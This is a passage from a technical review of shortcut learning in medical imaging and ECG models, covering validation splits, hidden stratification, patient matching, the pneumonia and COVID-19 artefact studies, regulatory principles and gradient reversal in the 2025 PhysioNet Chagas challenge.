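Predictions of features with a clear basis in the tissue generally lost less accuracy. Predictions of tumour grade in head and neck cancer were as accurate as before, as were predictions of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of breast cancer treatment. BRAF mutations and a type of DNA repair fault in colorectal cancer also remained detectable. Models in earlier studies, which involved some of the same researchers, had predicted both successfully in outside data. This is some evidence that site-preserving folds identify the right features.

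A score as low as 0.404 may be partly due to chance, because some of the genetic changes were rare. It could also mean that a stain colour associated with the gene fusion at the training hospitals was associated with its absence at the test hospitals.

Howard and colleagues found more direct evidence of a shortcut at the University of Chicago, the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. With random folds, the network was more likely to classify slides from Chicago's patients of European ancestry as African. This would happen if the network had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry. However, only three of the 20 patients in this comparison had European ancestry.

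A lower score doesn't always mean the original result was false. The researchers warn that site-preserving folds can also hide a real link between tissue and outcome if that link exists at only one hospital.

### Showing a model only one cancer type from a hospital

If a hospital contributes only one diagnosis to the training data, the model can perform worse on that hospital's patients with other diagnoses. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi, 2026) showed this with slides of two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from the same public collection.

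They first trained a network on both types from two centres and tested it on a third, Asterand. They then added Asterand's squamous images to the training data, but not its adenocarcinomas, and repeated the test:

| Asterand test images | Errors with no Asterand images in training | Errors after adding only its squamous images |
|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma | 48 of 256 (19%) | 198 of 256 (77%) |
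| Squamous cell carcinoma | 149 of 257 (58%) | 2 of 257 (1%) |

After training, the network classified nearly everything from Asterand as squamous. The total number of errors rose only from 197 to 200, so overall accuracy would have hidden the shift.

The researchers summarise the shift in a single number:

deceptive signal = change in error rate for the excluded type − average change in error rate for the included types

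Here the difference is 0.58 − (−0.57) = 1.15, on a scale from −2 to 2. A value near 0 means that adding one type from the centre affected both types about equally. A high value means that the errors moved from the included type to the excluded one.

The experiment was repeated with three networks and several combinations of centres, five times each. The average signal ranged from 0.13 to 1.01, apart from one published value of 1.15, which appears to be a mistake because the error rates beside it give 0.37.

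The signal for one network at Asterand was 0.13 or 1.01, depending on which cancer type the researchers left out. Where it was 0.13, the network already misclassified 63% of the left-out type before it had seen any Asterand images, so its error rate had less room to rise. Researchers should therefore leave out each type in turn before deciding that a model has no shortcut.

Part of the deceptive signal may have nothing to do with Asterand. Adding only squamous images makes squamous cancer more common in the training data, which could lead the network to predict it more often for images from any hospital. Adding the same number of squamous images from a different hospital would show how large this effect is.

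### Chest drains and hidden groups of patients

Testing a model on hospitals that weren't in its training data doesn't expose a shortcut that exists at all of them. Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs are an example, because doctors everywhere use them. Researchers can look for such a shortcut by dividing the test patients into those with and without the suspected feature.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The paper uses the term "hidden stratification" for this problem, in which a diagnosis contains unlabelled groups of patients and the model may do badly on some of them.

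Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with a network trained on CheXpert. Every test set had 300 patients with a collapsed lung and 300 without, and the researchers varied only how many of the sick patients had drains. The AUROCs from both groups of researchers were:

| Training and test data | Mixed | Sick patients with drains | Sick patients without drains |
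|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, tested on NIH (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert, tested on CheXpert (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert, tested on NIH (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The scores for patients without drains matter most to doctors, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment. In the NIH test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

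When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the gap between the two groups on CheXpert shrank only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08.

As in the earlier experiment with drains, differences in severity could explain some of these gaps. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) suggests that severity isn't the whole explanation. Its network was more confident that a lung had collapsed when the X-ray showed a drain, even in patients without a collapsed lung.

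### Matching patients with and without a fracture

Dividing patients by a single feature doesn't work well when there are many possible shortcuts. Matching handles several at once by pairing each sick patient in the test set with a healthy patient who is similar on every recorded variable except the disease. The model stays the same, but the recorded variables can no longer help it much.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) tried this on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Its network detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Hospital variables alone, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as urgent, predicted fractures better, with an AUROC of 0.89. The same kind of network could identify the scanner model almost perfectly.

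The researchers matched patients using Gower's method, which measures the difference between two patients on each variable and averages the results. For a category such as the scanner, the difference is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, it is the gap between the two values divided by the variable's full range. If the variables are scanner, sex and age, two patients who differ only in age, by a tenth of the range, have an average difference of (0 + 0 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.03.

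The researchers paired each of the 207 X-rays that showed a fracture with its closest available match, and tightened the matching in stages:

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 0.52 |

The final score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it is consistent with guessing. The network had apparently learned very little about what a fracture looks like. Matching only on age and sex, which is common in medical research, would not have revealed this. All the X-rays came from one hospital system, so it wasn't possible to hold out another system for testing.

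Matching could also lower a score by making the test harder. If doctors mark an X-ray as urgent when an injury looks serious, the matched patients without fractures may have other serious injuries. But when Badgeley and colleagues applied matching to an Australian hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match in the Australian data, so this was an easier test. The Australian model also had more fractures to learn from and used detailed images cropped to the hip joint, while the New York network used whole X-rays shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels.

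### Reporting scores within each site

Researchers who use random folds should report the AUROC within each site as well as the pooled one. In the earlier two-hospital example, the pooled score was 0.75 even though the score within each hospital was 0.5.

It helps to compare the pooled score and the scores within each site with the leave-source-out score. If the pooled score is much higher than the scores within sites, differences between hospitals are making the task look easier. If the score within a site falls when that site is left out of training, the model depends on something it learned there, which could be an artefact or a real difference in the local patients.

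Scores from small sites are imprecise. If a model's true AUROC is 0.80, an estimate from a site with 10 sick and 90 healthy patients has a margin of error of about ±0.17, by a standard approximation. With 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, the margin is about ±0.05. When many sites are small, researchers can compare each sick patient only with healthy patients from the same site, then add up the results across all sites. The first site would contribute 900 of these pairs and the second 90,000, so large sites dominate the combined score and it's worth reporting them separately too.

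AUROC can't be calculated within a site where all the patients are sick or all are healthy. If the data come from only two sources, one with all the sick patients and the other with all the healthy ones, leave-source-out validation is also impossible, because the training data would contain only one diagnosis. No split can solve this, so researchers need to collect data from the patients missing at each source.

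### What regulators ask for

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, sets out ten guiding principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The fourth is that training and test data should be independent. Under it, developers should consider and address every possible source of dependence, "including factors related to patients, sites, and data acquisition". The amount of external validation should be in proportion to the risk.

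The third and eighth principles also apply to acquisition. The third is that the data should adequately represent the intended patients, the setting and the measurement inputs, which for an ECG model would presumably include the machines and their filters. The eighth is that test plans should consider possible confounding factors.

The principles don't require leave-source-out validation or a separate score for each hospital. A developer could argue that random folds are suitable for a device used only at the training hospitals, but would find them harder to justify for a device sold elsewhere.

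IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, a draft released in April 2026, builds on these principles. The risks it lists include inputs unlike the training data and poor performance when a device is used in a different setting from the one where developers validated it. The draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to adopt.

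## Do shortcuts cause failure at new hospitals?

When a model scores worse at a new hospital, researchers often blame a shortcut. This explanation combines three claims, and each needs different evidence. Researchers can show that scores fall at new hospitals by comparing many models' internal and external results. To show that a model uses a shortcut, they need something like an intervention test. To show that the shortcut caused the fall, they need to change the link between artefact and diagnosis in the training data, keep everything else the same, and measure the score at a hospital that supplied no training data.

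Even if a model relies on a shortcut, the shortcut may not be why it fails at a new hospital. A skin model could rely on surgeons' ink marks but lose accuracy at a new clinic for another reason, such as the melanomas there being smaller and at an earlier stage.

### How often scores fall

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, including 21 for which it fell by at least 0.10. Four algorithms (about 5%) improved by at least 0.05, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

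The external datasets were much smaller than the development datasets, so chance must explain some of these changes. But chance alone would produce about as many large rises as large falls, and the review found 4 large rises and 42 large falls. The review is good evidence that scores usually fall, but it can't show why, because Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the fall.

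A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller losses but had much less evidence. It included only six studies of CT or MRI scans, and only four of them list an AUROC for both internal and external data. The median AUROC loss was about 0.03. The largest change was in a neck fracture detector. It still caught about 85% of fractures at the new site, but the share of patients without fractures that it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. The new patients were older, and older spines may simply be harder to read.

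Some models do not lose accuracy at new hospitals. *CheXternal* (2021) reports that eight chest X-ray models trained on a Stanford dataset performed about as well as radiologists, or better, on 420 X-rays from another institution. The review *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists an MRI model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital, and a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

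### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana University's network of hospitals. The Indiana images served only as an external test. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
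| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital each lost accuracy at the other, but neither did significantly worse at Indiana. This is only weak evidence that they transfer well, because just 39 of the 3,807 images from Indiana showed pneumonia and each score there has a margin of error of about ±0.08.

The network trained on both hospitals had the largest apparent drop, from a pooled score of 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. But it also had the best Indiana score of the three networks, and it did about as well there as on Mount Sinai's own patients. Most of the drop therefore comes from the inflated pooled score, not from worse performance at the new hospital.

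The same kind of network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the metal side marker would not have hidden the image's source.

A network also distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for this hospital alone could have used the department as a shortcut.

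### Changing only the difference in prevalence

None of this shows that the link between hospital and pneumonia caused a drop, so Zech and colleagues varied the link across five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In each cohort, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

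The "hospital alone" column is the site-only score, calculated here from those proportions.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal and external scores were almost the same when prevalence was equal, but they differed by 0.258 when it was skewed most heavily towards Mount Sinai. The Indiana patients, machines and labels were the same in every row, so they cannot explain why the gap changed.

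Nearly two-thirds of the extra gap came from a 0.160 rise in the internal score, and the rest came from a 0.091 fall in the external score. The rise is well outside the margin of error, but the fall is less certain. Each Indiana score has a margin of about ±0.09, and the published tests compare each network's internal score with its external one, not the five Indiana scores with each other. All four unbalanced networks did worse at Indiana than the balanced one, which makes a real effect likely, but the four results aren't independent because the networks were all tested on the same 39 sick patients.

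Changing the split also changed where the examples of pneumonia came from. In the top row, 990 of the 1,000 sick patients were from Mount Sinai, where most X-rays were taken with portable machines on very ill inpatients. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. A network trained on pneumonia almost only in very ill people might do worse at Indiana even if it didn't use the hospital's mark. This could explain part of the fall in external scores, but it can't explain all the results, because the internal scores rose in both directions.

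### COVID-19 detectors from separate collections

In early COVID-19 datasets, the positive and negative images often came from entirely different sources. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this split to find out what the published detectors had learned. Their Dataset I had 408 positive X-rays from a public collection on GitHub, many cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negatives came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 images.

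Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team had published both sets. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

The networks did very well on held-out images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. If "half" refers to the part of the AUROC above 0.5, a score near 1.0 would fall to about 0.75. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, describes the result more loosely as accuracy falling by half. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I, so taking both groups from one region hadn't solved the problem.

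The researchers then tested whether something other than shortcuts explained the drop. In case the network was too large, they trained a smaller one, as well as a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) on features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. Neither had a smaller drop. Predicting COVID-19 alone, instead of alongside 14 other findings, also made no difference. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models in all and found that the design mattered little.

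Another possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Images in scientific papers usually show visible signs of COVID-19, while in the Spanish collection a positive laboratory test was enough, even if the lungs looked normal. But the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease.

### Generated images and swapped markers

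To find out how the positive images differed from the negative ones, the team trained two generative networks to convert each kind into the other. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed side markers and written notes, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

The detectors usually gave a converted X-ray the opposite diagnosis from the original, so the generators had changed something the detectors used. This result can't show which change mattered, because the lungs and the markers changed together.

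In a cleaner test, the researchers manually swapped the side markers on one positive and one negative X-ray. The marker styles differed between the two collections. After the swap, the positive image's log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63, enough to lower a score from 0.95 to 0.06. The negative image's log-odds rose by 13.85, enough to raise a score from 0.001 to 0.999.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and the published p-value implies that only four raised the negative image's score more. A random patch of chest is less conspicuous than a metal letter, so an unfamiliar marker would have been a better control. But a reaction to conspicuous objects alone would not explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, each towards the collection that the new marker came from.

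They ran the same test on posture. Shoulders tended to sit at the top edge of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised its log-odds by 6.57, again more than nearly all the random patches did.

These edits show that the networks used artefacts. They don't measure how much of the lost performance those artefacts caused, because the researchers didn't retrain the networks with the markers and posture balanced and then repeat the external test.

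### Four other reasons for a drop

Patients may differ between hospitals, doctors may define the disease differently, a model may have overfitted in the ordinary sense, or a machine may produce poorer recordings. Each predicts something that a shortcut doesn't:

| Explanation | What would point to it instead of a shortcut | Zech and colleagues | DeGrave and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients or severity | The drop shrinks when the patients at both hospitals are equally ill | Kept the external patients the same, but not the severity of the training cases | Did not match patients on severity |
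| Different labels | The drop shrinks when one team relabels all the images | Did not relabel | Used a stricter definition for one source, and the drop remained |
| Ordinary overfitting | The score also falls on new patients from the training hospitals | Checked, and internal scores held up | Checked, and simpler models had the same drop |
| Poorer recordings | The drop remains after training with no link between device and diagnosis | Checked, and the drop nearly vanished | Could not check, because the coupling was complete |

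A model trained at the new hospital gives a rough idea of how hard its patients are to diagnose. In the pneumonia study, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH, a loss of 0.085. But the NIH's own network scored only 0.750 there, so about 0.05 of the loss may come from harder cases or poorer labels, and the remaining 0.03 or so from a failure to transfer. This split is approximate because the NIH network might also rely on local shortcuts.

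*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes a finer comparison, which scores each outside patient on how closely they resemble the patients the model was developed on. If the model does well on similar patients and badly on unfamiliar ones, it has trouble with the change in patient mix. To use this method when testing for shortcuts, researchers would have to score resemblance from facts such as age and severity rather than from the images, because a different scanner could make an ordinary patient look unfamiliar.

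Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that labels are the main problem. They trained models on several large X-ray collections and tested each on the others. The models still performed well on enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, but they did badly on pneumonia whenever the NIH data were involved. For "infiltration", a vague term for a shadow in the lung, the results were inverted between the NIH and Spanish collections.

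They reason that image differences between hospitals can't fully explain the results, because the models did well on over half of the findings and erratically on the rest. This argument works against poor image quality, which should affect many findings at once. It works less well against shortcuts, because each finding has its own link to the hospital. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found that an ECG's origin biased results only when the outcome was both hard to predict and unevenly distributed.

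Cohen and colleagues' comparison of models with each other is more persuasive. Some models from different hospitals gave very similar answers and still scored badly against the labels. Models that had learned different local shortcuts would be unlikely to agree, so the labels are the more likely cause of the low scores in those cases. Cohen and colleagues also found that when other teams had relabelled NIH images, agreement on pneumonia was as low as an F1 score of 10%.

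That is a problem for the pneumonia study, which used the NIH's labels. Its Mount Sinai labels were broader, because they counted a case whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. These different definitions could explain much of the drop in performance between the two hospitals. They less easily explain the high internal scores in the unbalanced cohorts, because the balanced cohort mixed the same two definitions.

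Labels can also raise an external score. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, AUROCs were 5% to 11% higher on the external images. The researchers attributed this to readers having agreed with each other on more of those images. The model also did better on images in its own dataset that readers had agreed on.

**Overfitting.** Both studies kept each patient's images in one part of the data wherever they could identify patients, so the models' high internal scores can't be explained by memorising individuals. Milder overfitting is harder to rule out across the literature. If developers try many models and report the one with the best internal score, that score will be slightly inflated by chance, and it will fall at the next hospital for that reason alone.

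Poorer recordings can also make a model do worse at a new hospital. An ECG machine with a 25 Hz filter can hide notches that a model needs, whether or not the filter was linked to the diagnosis in training. Any model would then do worse there, even one that had learned only disease. The filter-swap protocol distinguishes this problem from a shortcut for a single model, and training on data with no link between the artefact and the diagnosis does so for a whole dataset. In the balanced pneumonia cohort, the loss at Indiana was only 0.007, which suggests that poor images had little effect, although the margin of error is wide.

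### Splitting one drop between several causes

These explanations can all be true at once. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a drop in performance came from changes in image acquisition and how much came from changes in labelling. Their networks outlined brain damage from multiple sclerosis on MRI scans of 53 patients from four centres, labelled by seven annotators.

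The method estimates how the network would score if only one thing changed, by giving more weight to the training scans that look most like the new ones. It then uses Shapley values, which average each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could occur. Suppose a new scanner alone lowers the score by 4 points, a new annotator alone lowers it by 6, and both together lower it by 12. The scanner accounts for 4 points of the drop if it changes first and 12 − 6 = 6 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 5. The annotator's share is 7.

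When Gordaliza and colleagues switched annotators, labelling accounted for an average loss of 7.4% in overlap with the reference outlines, and acquisition for 1.6%. When they switched centres, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and labelling for 2.6%. The standard deviations were mostly larger than these averages, so the result for any one network could differ considerably from the average. They say the method still needs testing on artificial data where the true contributions of labelling and acquisition are known.

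Even a precise version would not isolate shortcuts, because "acquisition" includes both a scanner that blurs the damage and one that the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis.

### Shortcuts that still work at the next hospital

Like chest drains, the direction of the X-ray beam can be a shortcut that passes an external test. Doctors often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, while patients who can stand usually have it pass from back to front. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 80% of COVID-19 patients and 40% of other patients have front-to-back images. A network that recognises only the direction of the beam would score (1 + 0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.70 at both, so its external score would match its internal one even though it used no information about the lungs.

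DeGrave and colleagues checked whether shortcuts could also work on the external dataset. Networks trained to recognise the direction of the beam or the patient's sex still performed well on X-rays from the other dataset, and the difference in shoulder position appeared in both datasets. Part of the performance that remained in the external test could therefore also come from shortcuts.

They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but it depends on attributing the whole lost half to shortcuts. Some of it could have come from real signs of severe disease that didn't help with milder cases.

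Whether a shortcut still works at a new hospital probably depends on where it comes from. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) considers shortcuts related to demographics, treatment and image processing. A local processing setting may be absent at the next hospital, but portable scanners are used almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such common features of medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use.

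External results can also look good by coincidence. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), one network's risk estimates for a collapsed lung were more accurate at a new hospital, where the average error fell from 0.080 to 0.022. This was probably because collapsed lungs were more common there (5.9% compared with 3.5%), which happened to offset a mistake in the network's estimates.

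*Rethinking external validation for the target population* suggests testing on several varied outside groups before trusting a stable score. That would help with local artefacts, but not with the direction of the beam. For that, researchers need to calculate the score separately among patients with the same view, which would give 0.5 in the example above.

### What happens when a second hospital joins the training data

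Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often pooling data from two hospitals does harm, using four chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They trained one version of a network on data from one hospital and another on data from both, then tested each version on patients from both hospitals. They recorded accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and looked at the group with the lowest accuracy.

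Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When the total number of images was held constant, accuracy for that group fell in 51% of comparisons.

To test whether shortcuts were responsible, the researchers separated patients a shortcut would classify correctly from those it would misclassify. If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a network that guesses from the hospital alone will be right about A's sick patients and B's healthy ones. In 37 of the 47 comparisons, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others. This pattern is fairly good evidence of a shortcut, because a network that simply predicted disease less often would lose accuracy on sick patients in both groups.

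The effect also depended on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always improved detection of enlarged hearts and often worsened detection of pneumonia, although the prevalence of both differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was harder to detect, which fits the ECG results of Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues. Removing the difference in prevalence didn't always restore the lost accuracy. This required discarding images, which can itself lower accuracy, so the result doesn't rule out the shortcut, but it suggests that the difference in prevalence wasn't the only cause.

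A recent mammography study appears to show something similar. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on data from a Canadian screening programme, where 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. They then added abnormal cases, but no healthy ones, from two outside collections. On the same Canadian test patients, the AUROC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. Another classifier, built on the same image features to identify the source of each examination, distinguished the three datasets almost perfectly.

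Their own results cast doubt on their suggestion that the classifier had started to detect where an image came from. In another test, some of the positive images came from the outside collections and all the negatives were Canadian. A classifier that relied on origin should have scored very well, since every outside image was positive, but this one scored only about 0.65.

Unless very few of those positives came from outside, the classifier made little use of the images' origin, even though that information was available. Dilution is a simpler explanation for the drop. Every batch of 80 training images contained 20 positives, so outside cancers, many of them obvious, must have replaced some of the subtle Canadian ones. An easily recognised source can therefore accompany a drop in performance without causing it.

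### How much of the drop is due to shortcuts?

The causal evidence is strongest where researchers varied the link between artefact and disease themselves. In the pneumonia cohorts, changing this link created nearly all of the gap between internal and external scores. Bender and colleagues found a similar effect with two photoacoustic devices. Both devices had supplied training data, so the experiment shows that performance drops when the link disappears, but it doesn't test whether a model fails on an unfamiliar device.

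Other recent experiments use similar designs. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) trains on data in which the shortcut is linked to the diagnosis, then tests on three sets, one with the original proportions, one with no link and one with the link reversed in 95% of images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* varies how often an artificial mark agrees with the diagnosis in training, then balances the mark in the test images. These designs control the link very well, but artificial marks and rearranged test sets can't show how strong such links are across real hospitals.

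Much of the remaining evidence is correlational. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, a network whose heat maps concentrated on one area of the right lung transferred worse than one with more diffuse maps. The researchers connect that area to treated patients, but the two networks could have differed in many other ways. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that marking the diseased areas in the training images improved external performance. Less reliance on shortcuts could explain the improvement, but so could the extra information the markings gave the network about the disease. The shuffling estimates of Ong Ly and colleagues followed the external scores quite closely, but this is also only a correlation.

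For datasets with complete coupling, such as the early COVID-19 collections, shortcuts probably caused most of the drop in performance at new hospitals. The networks demonstrably used artefacts, and the drop persisted in checks on model size and label definition. The main alternative explanation that nobody ruled out is a difference in disease severity. The models probably did little harm to patients, since DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent".

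For a typical algorithm in the review by Yu and colleagues, no one can say how much of the performance drop at new hospitals comes from shortcuts. Shortcuts could explain most of the drop in one study and none of it in another. Stricter labels or patients who are harder to diagnose could explain a drop as small as 0.05, and few developers report the checks that would distinguish these causes from shortcuts.

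ECG researchers could use the pneumonia study's design. They would take equal numbers of patients from two hospitals with different filters, keep the overall share of heart attacks fixed, and vary only how the cases are split between the hospitals. The heart attacks should be equally severe at both, which the pneumonia study couldn't ensure. The third hospital, used for external testing, would need about 400 patients with heart attacks, compared with the 39 pneumonia patients at Indiana. That would shrink the margin of error on each external score from about ±0.09 to ±0.03, small enough to show whether the link between hospital and diagnosis lowers performance at the third hospital or only inflates the score at the first two.

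## Can the artefact be removed?

Developers can edit out an artefact they understand, for example by filtering every record the same way. They can also use a training method that learns how the sources differ and suppresses those differences, which doesn't require anyone to identify the artefact. But when each diagnosis comes from its own source, this method can also suppress signs of disease, because disease is then one of the differences. Teams in the 2025 PhysioNet Challenge, an annual contest in analysing medical recordings, tried both approaches on the same ECGs.

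### A contest with coupled training data

The contest was about Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that insects spread in Latin America. Drugs can stop it from progressing in the early stages, when people have few or no symptoms. Later it can damage the heart, and the damage often shows on an ECG. A blood test can confirm the infection, but Brazil can test only a small share of its population. Reyna and colleagues, who organised the contest, therefore asked teams to use ECGs to rank patients for testing.

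| Dataset | Role | ECGs | Origin | Samples per second | Chagas labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | training | about 340,000 | Brazil | 400 | self-reported, 2% positive |
| SaMi-Trop | training | 1,631 | Brazil | 400 | blood test, all positive |
| PTB-XL | training | 21,799 | Europe | 500 | all presumed negative |
| REDS-II | hidden validation and test | 1,979 | Brazil | 300 | blood test, about half positive |
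| SaMi-Trop 3 | hidden test | 3,854 | Brazil | 300 to 1,000 | blood test, 28.5% positive |
| ELSA-Brasil | hidden test | 13,739 | Brazil | 300 | blood test, 2% positive |

SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL have the most reliable labels of the training sets, but every SaMi-Trop patient is labelled positive and every PTB-XL patient negative, so the source completely determines the label. The organisers presumed that the PTB-XL patients were negative because Chagas disease isn't endemic in Europe. Only CODE-15% has both positives and negatives, but its patients reported their own diagnoses, so some labels are wrong.

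A model's score is the share of infected patients it ranks in the top 5%, roughly the share of people the region can test. If 200 people in a group of 10,000 are infected and the model puts 60 of them in its top 500, it scores 0.30. Choosing 500 people at random would catch about 10 of the 200, so random selection scores about 0.05.

A model could score well on the training data just by recognising which dataset each ECG came from. If it ranked all the SaMi-Trop ECGs first, then the CODE-15% ones in random order, it would score about 0.24 on the three training sets combined, nearly five times chance, based on the counts in the table. On SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL alone, it would get the highest possible score.

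### FjordNet and gradient reversal

Dong and colleagues, competing as FjordNet, left out CODE-15% because nobody had verified its labels. The remaining labels were more reliable, but the dataset a recording came from now completely predicted its label.

They first tried to make the two remaining datasets look alike. They filtered every ECG to 0.5–45 Hz, resampled it to 500 Hz, kept the middle seven seconds and rescaled the voltages. When they trained a network to separate Chagas from non-Chagas ECGs, it still overfitted quickly. Applying the same filter to every ECG can't undo what the original machines did to the QRS and ST segment. A mark shared by a whole dataset would not lower the score on held-out ECGs from that dataset, so the network may also have memorised individual ECGs.

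They next tried adversarial training, which aims to make a network's features uninformative about the source. The network had a shared encoder, which turned each ECG into 768 numbers, and two small output layers (heads). One head predicted the diagnosis and the other predicted the dataset. Both heads were trained in the usual way, but a gradient reversal layer sat between the encoder and the dataset head. This layer passed the 768 numbers forward unchanged, but multiplied the gradient coming back from the dataset head by −λ, where λ rose from 0 to at most 0.5 during training.

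The dataset head therefore kept trying to recognise the dataset, while the encoder changed in whatever way made this harder. In effect, the encoder minimised

diagnosis loss − λ × dataset loss

This works best when a patient's diagnosis does little to predict which dataset they came from, because the encoder can then discard the artefact and keep the signs of disease. If all the Chagas patients come from one dataset and all the others from another, the two heads are predicting the same thing, so the encoder can't remove the information that identifies the dataset without also removing the signs of disease.

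Suppose both heads give a SaMi-Trop ECG a score of 0.8. With cross-entropy loss, the diagnosis head pushes the encoder to raise that score with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The reversed gradient from the dataset head pushes the encoder to lower it with a strength of λ × 0.2, or 0.1 when λ is 0.5. If the two heads have the same weights, the encoder's gradient is (1 − λ) times what it would be without reversal. The gradient is halved when λ is 0.5, and the encoder learns nothing when λ is 1. Gradient reversal weakens the training signal for the artefact and the disease by the same factor, so it does not make the network favour the disease.

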